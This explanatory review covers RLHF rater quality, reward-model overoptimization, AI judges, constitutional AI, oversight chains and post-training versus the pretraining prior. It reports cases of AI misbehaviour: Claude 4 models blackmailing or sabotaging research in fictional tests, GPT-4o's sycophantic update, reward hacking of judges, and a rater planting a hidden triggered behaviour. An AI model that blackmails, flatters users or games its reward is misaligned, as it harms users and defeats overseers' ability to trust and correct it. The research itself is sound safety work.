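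Eight days later, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) described projects that can involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to one internal document. The rules forbid them to use AI for the work. Two contractors said that people had lost their jobs for doing so, and another shared what they said was their own termination letter. Other contractors check the work for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast completion. These reviewers are not allowed to use detection software, which their instructions describe as unreliable, or to tell a colleague what made them suspect AI use.

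Another contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output. They weren't sure it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also rating.

Scattered random or dishonest votes mostly have little effect on a majority decision. If 10% of raters choose at random and the rest are right 70% of the time, average accuracy falls to 68%, and a majority vote of eleven raters is right 90% of the time instead of 92%. The effect is the same if, instead, 5% of raters always vote against their honest judgement. How many raters behave like this is unknown, since the evidence is a handful of anonymous interviews.

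Raters' use of AI is a different problem, because their judgements are no longer independent. If eleven raters paste in the same chatbot's opinion, they supply only one judgement between them, and any bias in that chatbot enters the data. Deliberate sabotage could also do more damage if it were targeted. Casper and colleagues describe a rater who prefers harmful answers only when a particular phrase appears in the prompt, which could plant a hidden behaviour in the model. Few other raters would see prompts with that phrase, so few could outvote the saboteur. Casper and colleagues thought it unclear how feasible such an attack would be.

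### Which problems better practice can fix

Casper and colleagues divide the problems with human feedback into tractable ones, which better methods could address within RLHF, and fundamental ones, which would require a method other than RLHF. Their tractable problems include careless mistakes, biased or malicious raters, and missing information. Their fundamental problems include tasks that are too hard for people to judge, the fact that raters can be misled, and the trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback. They describe the distinction as soft, and later evidence suggests it is softer for some problems than for others.

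Careless mistakes in human feedback can be reduced with little computation. Song and colleagues scored every training pair in HH-RLHF in less than ten hours on a single graphics processor. A version of their method that deleted the suspicious pairs, without using an AI arbitrator, produced most of the improvement.

Dishonest rating is harder to classify as a tractable or a fundamental problem. It is tractable in principle, because a company can pay raters better, check more of their work and have several people judge each pair. But companies often pay raters per item, which rewards speed, and each of those remedies makes a judgement more expensive. A company with a fixed budget must then collect fewer judgements, a trade-off that Casper and colleagues call fundamental.

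Chandna and colleagues repaired one setting of the experiment by Wen and colleagues, mainly by showing the reward model and the language model the whole story. The experiment had looked like a clear case of people being misled, but in that setting the main remedy was to supply missing information, which is on the list of tractable problems. This is possible when the relevant facts fit into a story of 5,000 tokens. It is less useful when checking an answer would take a specialist several days, because a company could supply all the information and still not pay anyone to read it.

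The strongest evidence for a fundamental limit comes from cases where raters had enough information and time but still made mistakes. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people evaluating a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. Hiring more people of the same ability would not necessarily help, since they may all miss the same errors. AI assistance might help, but raters would then have to decide how far to trust the assistant.

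## Reward models and AI judges as stand-ins for people

A stand-in judge is any learned system that scores outputs in place of a person. Some are reward models, like the one that scored InstructGPT's outputs after raters had finished their rankings. Others are AI judges, which are language models that developers prompt with instructions or a list of criteria, like the GPT judge that chose between answers for OLMo 3.

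A stand-in judge can score every output, but only on the assumption that patterns in a limited set of judgements also hold for outputs nobody judged. This assumption can fail even if no rater made a mistake. If raters compared answers of 50 to 300 words, and the longer answer was usually better because it contained more information, a reward model could predict their choices well by rewarding length. It might then give its top score to a rambling answer of 2,000 words, although no rater had ever seen one. Training makes the problem worse because it pushes the language model towards whatever scores highly. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies.

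### Over-optimising a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how hard developers can optimise against a reward model before the outputs get worse. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the team replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its "gold" score as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the team trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which the optimisation never used.

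They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model's parameters alone: the model generates n outputs for a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the team measured the distance from the starting model as d = √KL, using the same divergence as in the RLHF objective. For best-of-n sampling, KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score R, set to zero for the starting model, followed two simple formulas:

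R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation drags it down. Both depend on the proxy and its training data. (This β is unrelated to the penalty weight β in the RLHF objective.)

The table applies the first formula with the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25. In the table, the proxy score rises in proportion to d, as it roughly did in the experiments. Gold scores are in standard deviations.

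| Outputs per prompt (n) | KL | d | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, or about 150 outputs per prompt. By 60,000 outputs, it has lost a third of its gain, while the proxy score keeps rising. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.4, it reaches 1.79 at a d of about 4.5 and loses the whole gain by a d of 12.2.

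Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Gao and colleagues mainly blame extrapolation for the fall in gold score: optimisation leads to outputs unlike those the proxy learned from, where its rules of thumb stop working. Random noise in the proxy would not cause this fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise of equal variance, both normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score would bring half a point of gold score on average. The gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would not fall.

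One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 outputs, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100, the proxy's top-scoring output was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. The curve describes averages over many prompts, so individual prompts can depart from it, and the gold model is not an ideal judge of riddles.

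Larger proxies and more comparisons both reduced the damage, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, and did not improve the score at a given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Collecting fresh judgements during training should help more. If developers split training into k equal stages and retrain the reward model on new comparisons before each one, the formula implies an extra gain of β · d · ln k. In the reinforcement learning example, two stages instead of one would add 1.24 to the peak of 1.79. The team derived this result from simplifying assumptions and did not test it.

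### What later work changed

Training without a separate reward model, as OLMo 3's developers did with DPO, does not avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

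The true score does not always rise and then fall as a model is optimised against a proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis in which it could also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A proxy that scored every output exactly three points too high, for example, would still rank them correctly, so optimising against it would do no harm. The paper uses a similar example to argue that the size of a judge's error matters less than which behaviours the error favours.

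Gao and colleagues had no clear rule for how the curve depends on the number of human comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from an idealised model in which the gold scores of possible outputs are independent and normally distributed. The average gain over the starting model can be no larger than

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

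where σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the probability that any given output is relevant to a new prompt. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. With few comparisons, moving further from the starting model can't help, because the data do not contain enough information to guide the move.

Extra judgements raise the limit set by the data slowly, because the limit depends on the logarithm of their number. Even in the most favourable case, with p = 1, a 500-fold increase from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%, from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule over the same range, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the labels. The best achievable gain followed the square root of ln M closely, although a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for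 the smallest proxies. They have not yet tested the rule with human judgements, or by training a language model instead of selecting among its outputs.

AI judges with written criteria have the same weakness. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o-mini checked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for that question. Every 20 steps, the team had both this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much per token, which made it too expensive to use on every training answer.

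On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between the judges grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Many criteria were generic, such as "well-organized", so an answer could meet them by following a tidy template, whatever its content.

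Yang and colleagues' remedy was to leave out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick would always work. For the same model on the science questions, the stronger judge's average score late in training was as high as 57.4% with the remedy, compared with 50.4% without it. The remedy slowed the decline, but the score still fell at least 16 points from its peak. The peaks were similar with and without the remedy, so a developer who checked the stronger judge's scores and stopped training near the peak would have kept most of the benefit even without it.

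### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter. On 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

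OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The company trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

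A small change in weights can be enough to make training favour a different answer. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.5 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 1.5 points higher. With weights of 90% and 10%, the candid answer leads by 0.30. With weights of 70% and 30%, the flattering answer leads by 0.10. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its own.

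Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

The trial was unlikely to catch the fault because, like the new reward, it largely measured whether users liked the answers in front of them. The useful warning came from people who had spent time with the model but could not quantify what bothered them. OpenAI has since said it will treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release and will add tests for sycophancy. It called its diagnosis an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes.

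### AI feedback from written principles

Developers can also write down what they want a judge to value. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, a paper from Anthropic, replaced human judgements about harm with roughly ten written principles, which they called a constitution. The training goes as follows:

1. A model trained only to be helpful receives a prompt that someone wrote to provoke a harmful reply. Asked how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app for the purpose.
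2. A fixed instruction asks the same model to criticise its answer in light of a principle. The critique points out that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. A further instruction asks for a rewrite, and the new answer advises against the hack. The model can repeat the critique and rewrite several times, with a principle drawn at random each time.
4. The developers fine-tune a pretrained model on the final answers.
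5. The fine-tuned model gives two answers to each harmful prompt, and an AI judge chooses the one that better fits a principle.
6. The developers fit a reward model to these choices, mixed with human comparisons for helpfulness, and use it for reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The evaluation instructions probably contributed to this result, because they told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The crowdworkers who supplied the earlier training data had often rewarded evasion.

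Ten written principles are easier to inspect than tens of thousands of comparisons, whose combined effect nobody can summarise. But an AI judge still has to interpret the principles. If it took "harmful" to cover any mention of a weapon, it would mark down good answers about military history in every comparison, and reading the principles would not reveal the error. Bai and colleagues warn that AI supervision further automates decisions and may obscure them. They also say it will succeed only if the supervising model keeps pace with the model it supervises and stays aligned with what people intend.

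### How Anthropic uses a constitution in 2026

The method has since grown well beyond those six steps. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the current constitution for Anthropic's Claude models, explains over 84 pages why Anthropic wants the models to behave as it describes. Anthropic says it uses the constitution at several stages of training. Claude models use it to write documents about the constitution, conversations in which it might matter and answers that follow it, and to rank possible answers. All of this material can help train later models. Anthropic also treats the constitution as the final authority, with which all other training and instructions should agree.

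People still decide what the constitution requires, but they no longer write all of it. Askell and colleagues credit several Claude models with commenting on drafts and writing the first version of some passages. They also acknowledge that training is "still far from perfect" and that a given model could have harmful values, which is one of their reasons for asking Claude not to undermine human correction.

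In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to have an AI review training data against the constitution. Claude wrote conversations in which a user wants advice about an ethical dilemma, drafting and improving each request before answering it. It then reviewed the whole conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on the results and tested it in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It misbehaved in about 1% of cases, compared with 22% before this training and 19% when they left out the final review and rewrite.

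In the same project, an AI judge had removed examples of bad behaviour from an earlier dataset, but training on the rest reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The team then tried selecting examples with the preference model from their RLHF training, which did even worse. They think the model was poorly calibrated for these situations; Claude's own training had left a similar gap.

### Critiques, debate and weak-to-strong training

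An AI can also help a person judge rather than replace them. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model to point out faults in code. On code with naturally occurring model errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human-written ones 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as the model did alone, and they reported fewer false ones.

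In debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. The judges could see which of the debaters' quotations from the story were genuine, but many real disputes have no such text to settle them.

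In weak-to-strong training, developers train a strong model on a less capable model's labels and hope it learns the task without copying the mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2. On language tasks, their best method typically closed nearly 80% of the gap between the weak model and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. In predicting which ChatGPT answer people would prefer, ordinary fine-tuning usually closed only about 10% of the gap between weak and strong models. Reward models do this task, so the weakest result is the one most relevant to stand-in judges. The models in the study are now old, and the percentages may differ for current ones.

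### Who checks the judge?

Stand-in judges are hard to verify, because an AI checker would itself need checking and human checkers face the same limits that made a stand-in necessary. Research on over-optimisation has the same problem. Gao and colleagues used a reward model as their gold judge, Yang and colleagues used a Claude model, and neither team could say how far its gold scores were from the truth.

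One proposal is a chain in which each trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next checker. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often such a chain would succeed across a gap of 400 Elo points (in chess, the stronger player would expect to score about 91% of the points). They put the success rate at 52% for debate and between 9% and 14% for three other oversight games. A chain of judges therefore still needs some outside check.

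Statistics offers a way to use a judge without trusting it. The AI judge scores every output, people recheck a random sample, and the average disagreement in the sample corrects the overall figure. Machine-learning researchers call this prediction-powered inference, and survey statisticians have long used similar estimators. In symbols,

corrected rate = judge's rate on all outputs + average of (person's verdict − judge's verdict) in the sample,

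where a verdict is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Take a judge that flags 2.0% of a million outputs as failures. People recheck 1,000 outputs chosen at random from the whole million, whether the judge flagged them or not. They find five failures that the judge missed and no false alarms, so the average difference is 5/1,000, or 0.5 percentage points. The corrected rate is 2.5%. The standard error is √(0.005 × 0.995 / 1,000), about 0.22 points, which gives a 95% margin of plus or minus 0.4 points. (With only five misses, this margin is approximate.)

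Without the judge, 1,000 human verdicts and a failure rate of 2.5% would give a margin of error of about 1 percentage point. People would have to check roughly 4,900 outputs to match the precision of the corrected estimate. A bad judge would disagree with people more often, which would widen the margin, but the human-checked sample would still correct the judge's average error. So nobody has to certify the judge first, and the chain of checks ends with the people who recheck the sample.

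The correction is valid only for the outputs that people sampled, and training changes the outputs. On Yang and colleagues' medical questions, the training judge's score was initially 29 points above the stronger judge's. Subtracting that initial gap from the training judge's later score of 72% would have given an estimate of 43%, but the stronger judge's score was by then about 28%. People therefore have to keep sampling throughout training. The correction also doesn't fix the reward, because subtracting the same 29 points from every answer's score leaves their order unchanged, and the model would go on learning the same tricks.

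The method also fails for very rare faults, because a random sample will usually contain none of them. If one output in 100,000 contains a dangerous instruction and the judge misses all of them, there are ten in the million outputs. A random sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including even one. If people find none, the correction for this fault is zero. If they find one, the estimate jumps to 1,000 in the million, a hundred times too high. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, people would have to recheck about 300,000 outputs, which would take 10,000 hours at two minutes each.

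Errors that people share with the judge are worse, because rechecking doesn't reveal them. The correction uses only disagreements between the judge and people, and treats the people's answers as correct. If another 1% of the million outputs contain a false claim that both the judge and the recheckers accept, the true failure rate is 3.5%, but the corrected estimate is still 2.5%. Rechecking 100,000 outputs instead of 1,000 would shrink the margin of error from 0.4 points to 0.04, but the estimate would still be about one point too low. Such errors are likely when the judge was trained on human comparisons, since it will have learned whatever the raters found convincing.

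## What feedback changes in a pretrained model and what it leaves in place

Raters and stand-in judges score a model's behavior in situations that developers choose for training, but many other situations arise once people use the model. Coverage is the range of situations represented in post-training, compared with the range that arises in use. A situation includes the language and the tools involved as well as the topic. A model may have had feedback on thousands of medical questions in English chats, but none on running a clinic's booking software with instructions in Vietnamese. With 200 topics, 50 languages and 20 sets of tools, there would be 200,000 combinations, more than six times the number of prompts in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage.

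The pretraining prior is how a model tends to behave after pretraining alone. For example, a model with no post-training that is given the opening of a story about an AI facing shutdown will tend to continue it the way similar texts in its pretraining data do, and many of those texts are science fiction.

Put together, the two notions give an argument for worrying about unread text:

1. People and stand-in judges give feedback in a sample of situations.
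2. In other situations, the model falls back on what it learned from the corpus.
3. Nobody reviewed the corpus.
4. Unreviewed text therefore governs some of the model's behaviour.

Nobody disputes that feedback comes from a sample. Nobody reviewed the web text in the corpus either, although classifiers select it and developers now add some documents written for training. The claim that a model falls back on its pretrained prior outside the sample is doubtful. InstructGPT's feedback was almost all in English, yet it changed how the models behaved in other languages, so a model does not return to its prior as soon as it meets inputs unlike those that received feedback.

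### The optimum under a KL penalty

The RLHF objective shows what feedback would do if training worked perfectly. For a single prompt x, the training algorithm tries to maximise

Σ π(y|x) · [r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))],

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. The best possible model is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) over all outputs. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short:

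1. Take logarithms of the formula for π* and solve for the reward: r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β ln Z(x).
2. Put this expression into the objective. The π₀ terms cancel, which leaves β ln Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).
3. Z(x) does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two models are identical. The objective is therefore largest when π = π*.

So the optimum multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the output's score. Suppose 1% of the starting model's answers to some prompt contain a dangerous instruction, and the reward model scores those answers three points below the rest.

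| β | Factor applied to the odds | Share of dangerous answers after training | Expected number in 10 million answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 in 2,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.0025 | 1 in 40,000 | 250 |
| 0.2 | 0.0000003 | 1 in 320 million | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | about 10⁻¹³ | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.00000001 |

An exponential is never zero, so a penalised output becomes rarer but not impossible if the starting model could produce it. Whether this matters depends on β, the strength of the KL penalty. At β = 0.5, a popular service would produce the dangerous answer regularly, while at 0.1 it would never do so in any realistic amount of use.

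Outputs that differ in quality but get the same score from the reward model are a bigger problem. The formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same as in the starting model, π₀. Suppose π₀ gives current medical advice 70% of the time and outdated advice 30% of the time, and the reward model gives both the same score. Even perfect training would leave the split at 70 to 30.

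### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. Feedback on one prompt therefore changes the answers to others, including prompts that never appeared in training. The objective averages only over the training prompts, so we cannot derive from it how the model will answer other prompts, including whether it will go back to imitating the pretraining corpus.

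Training also uses a limited number of sampled outputs. Suppose the algorithm samples one output for each of 30,000 prompts, and each output has a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing a particular dangerous instruction. There is a 74% chance that the instruction never appears, so the reward model never penalises it. Its probability may still go up or down, but only as a side effect of training on other outputs.

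OLMo 3's developers dropped the KL penalty from reinforcement learning. Without it, the optimal policy gives only the top-scoring output, however improbable that output was under π₀. Real training stops well short of this optimum. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites work in which reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs tended to end close to the starting model, even with no explicit incentive to stay there.

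DPO, the method OLMo 3's developers used for preference pairs, has the same optimum as RLHF. Step 1 of the proof expresses the reward in terms of probabilities. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so ln Z(x) cancels and

P(A beats B) = σ(β ln(π(A|x) / π₀(A|x)) − β ln(π(B|x) / π₀(B|x))).

DPO adjusts π until these probabilities fit the recorded preferences. But it learns from a fixed set of pairs, and its loss doesn't directly control the probability of any output outside them.

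### The view that post-training only selects a style

If post-training only selected from things the model could already do, the corpus would determine nearly everything else. The best-known argument that post-training works this way is *LIMA*, a 2023 paper by Zhou and colleagues. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and people often liked its answers as much as those of models with far more post-training. They concluded that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which formats and styles to use with people.

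Much of the later evidence, which Qu (2026) reviews in *Primitives and Paths*, comes from mathematics and code, where programs can check the answers. In some studies, a model tries each problem many times. After reinforcement learning, models do much better on the first attempt, but the pretrained models often catch up given enough attempts. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. In such cases, training has made a rare success reliable, which fits the view in *LIMA* fairly well.

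Other studies do not fit it. In one that Qu describes, researchers taught models two functions, f and g, separately, and reinforcement learning then taught them the combination f(g(x)), which they had never seen. Qu argues that the outcome depends on where the model starts. In tests with three small models, reinforcement learning failed when no complete solution ever turned up among the samples, even if the model had mastered every part. After a modest amount of supervised practice with combinations, it worked. (Researchers in this debate also use "coverage" in another sense, for the probability that a pretrained model gives to good answers.)

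Outside mathematics, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared how well models predict human behaviour before and after post-training. The pretrained version did better in almost every pair. The differences were small on average but grew over successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. Post-training had therefore changed more than style, since predicting what a person will do is not a matter of tone or layout.

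The claim that post-training only selects a style is wrong if taken literally. The weaker claim that post-training mostly works with what pretraining supplies still looks right for abilities, but it is less informative about tendencies. For example, nearly every large model could write a blackmail letter, so the safety question is under what circumstances it would write one.

### Elasticity

Post-training may also be easy to undo. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) calls a model elastic if a small amount of further training moves it back towards its pretrained behaviour.

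Their main theorem applies to a model trained on a large pretraining dataset, then a small alignment dataset, then a much smaller fine-tuning dataset. If the pretraining data is k times the size of the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data changes roughly k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data as the fine-tuning dataset grows. With a trillion tokens of pretraining data and a billion of alignment data, k is 1,000. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weak spring much further than the stiff one.

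The theorem needs some strong assumptions:

- The model behaves like a compression program that learns the beginnings of texts perfectly to a certain depth and nothing beyond it.
- The datasets are independent of one another.
- In each dataset, the probabilities of different texts follow a Pareto distribution (a few texts are very common and most are rare) with the same parameters.
- The model has learned all the data together.

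The assumption of joint learning is the hardest to accept because it implies that only the size of a dataset matters. In real training, alignment data comes after pretraining, and the order matters. The definitions also seem to contain a mistake. The paper measures fit by subtracting the compressed length of the data from a constant, so a higher value should be better, but it treats a higher value as worse. I would treat the theorem as an analogy and put more weight on the experiments.

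In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned pretrained models and saved three copies of each during training. They then trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the answers of later ones. The loss was lower for the later copies trained on earlier answers in all 27 comparisons, which the researchers took as a sign that models return to their pretrained behavior more easily than they leave it. Some of the gaps were tiny (0.2320 against 0.2327, for instance). An earlier copy's answers may also be more predictable, which would lower the loss for any model trained on them.

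The other experiment is more convincing. The team trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe replies, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more good examples behaved better at first, but their behaviour worsened faster with a small amount of training on bad ones. The decline then slowed as they neared their original behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and those with more pretraining.

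Even so, elasticity describes how a model responds to further training, which doesn't establish how it will behave in new situations, and the argument depends on the latter. A model that is easy to retrain can still behave well in every situation until someone retrains it.

### The Claude 4 case

The best-documented case of a gap in coverage comes from Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In a fictional test scenario, a model working through a company's email learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes responded with blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations: training had accidentally rewarded bad behaviour, training for other abilities had generalised badly, or safety training had left a gap and the model had reverted to its pretraining prior.

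They now believe the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all the data meant to make Claude 4 helpful, honest and harmless consisted of ordinary chats, with no examples of a model using tools to act by itself. That had been enough while people mostly used the models for chat. They suggest that in the blackmail test, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as one would expect from its pretraining text. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if some of the safety training applied only to the character of that name.

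The team first tried training the model on scenarios similar to the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of these, and the team trained on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well. This filtered dataset cut misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The team then had the model write its answers under an extra instruction to think about its ethics and values, and removed that instruction before training. The actions in the transcripts were just as good as before, but the answers now also explained the reasons for them. Misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and to about 1% when the team increased the data from 29 million to 85 million tokens.

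Training on conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma worked as well with 3 million tokens, about one twenty-eighth as many. These conversations looked much less like the tests, since the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. Training on data that resembles the tests can make their results misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios resembling the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

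Other repairs were meant to change the prior itself. The team continued training a pretrained model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, none of them specifically about blackmail. After some ordinary chat training, the blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents. The team also added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to existing chat exercises. The tools were useless for the tasks, but the model improved faster on the tests.

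The diagnosis is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect, because a fix can work without showing what caused the problem. Kutasov and colleagues rule out the other two explanations on the grounds that misbehaviour kept falling during further reinforcement learning. But that run used exercises aimed at harmlessness, so it could not show whether training for coding or other abilities had caused the misbehaviour. They also say their tests cannot rule out that Claude would act harmfully in other situations.

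Encouragingly for human supervision, people can review all of a dataset this size, though not all of the corpus. Three million tokens is about 2.25 million words, which one person could read in 156 hours, or roughly four working weeks. The reader could check that every piece of advice was sound, but could not tell from the dataset how the model would behave with a company's email.

### Whether the effects of earlier text survive

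Several teams have tested the prior more directly by changing the text a model sees before post-training while keeping the later stages the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. In one version, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents about AIs that behave well under pressure, while another version included documents about AIs that behave badly. They tested the models on questions that offered a good action and a bad one, in scenarios similar to those in the documents.

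Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time, the model trained with bad examples 51% and the model trained with good examples 9%. All three then went through the same fine-tuning and DPO, modelled on OLMo 3's. Afterwards, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34% of the time and the model trained with good examples 9%. In the main experiment, the harm from the bad examples did not last. After post-training, the model trained with them did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because it represented more clearly the behaviour that the later training discouraged.

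OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) then tested the same documents on a larger model, the size of o4-mini. Researchers gave one version the good examples and another the bad ones, then trained both with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning. On the two-choice questions, the models still differed in the expected direction, but by less. On more realistic chat tests, their results were mostly similar, and on one benchmark the model given bad examples behaved better. When the models worked as agents, the average differences disappeared.

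Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied what happens when later training contradicts the earlier text. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fair rules or by picking the cheapest crew. Midtraining on 190 million tokens taught a model one motive or the other. They then fine-tuned on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In tests where the motives conflicted, the model taught to follow the charter did so 90% of the time, and the model taught to minimize cost chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

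Next they replaced 164 (2%) of the examples with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model picked the cheapest crew 46% of the time. In conversation, the charter model still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before, so a rater reading its chats would have had no reason to suspect that its behaviour had changed.

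Midtraining also had a limited effect on rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. When the largest model was trained on documents about all seven clauses of the charter but on demonstrations of only five, it followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the documents. In a smaller model, the documents raised the rate from 26% to 37%. Most results came from a single training run in a simple invented setting, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

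A value can also fade without training that contradicts it. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on documents that linked good outcomes with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on their test, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers, though the documents contained far more text than the questions and answers did. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training.

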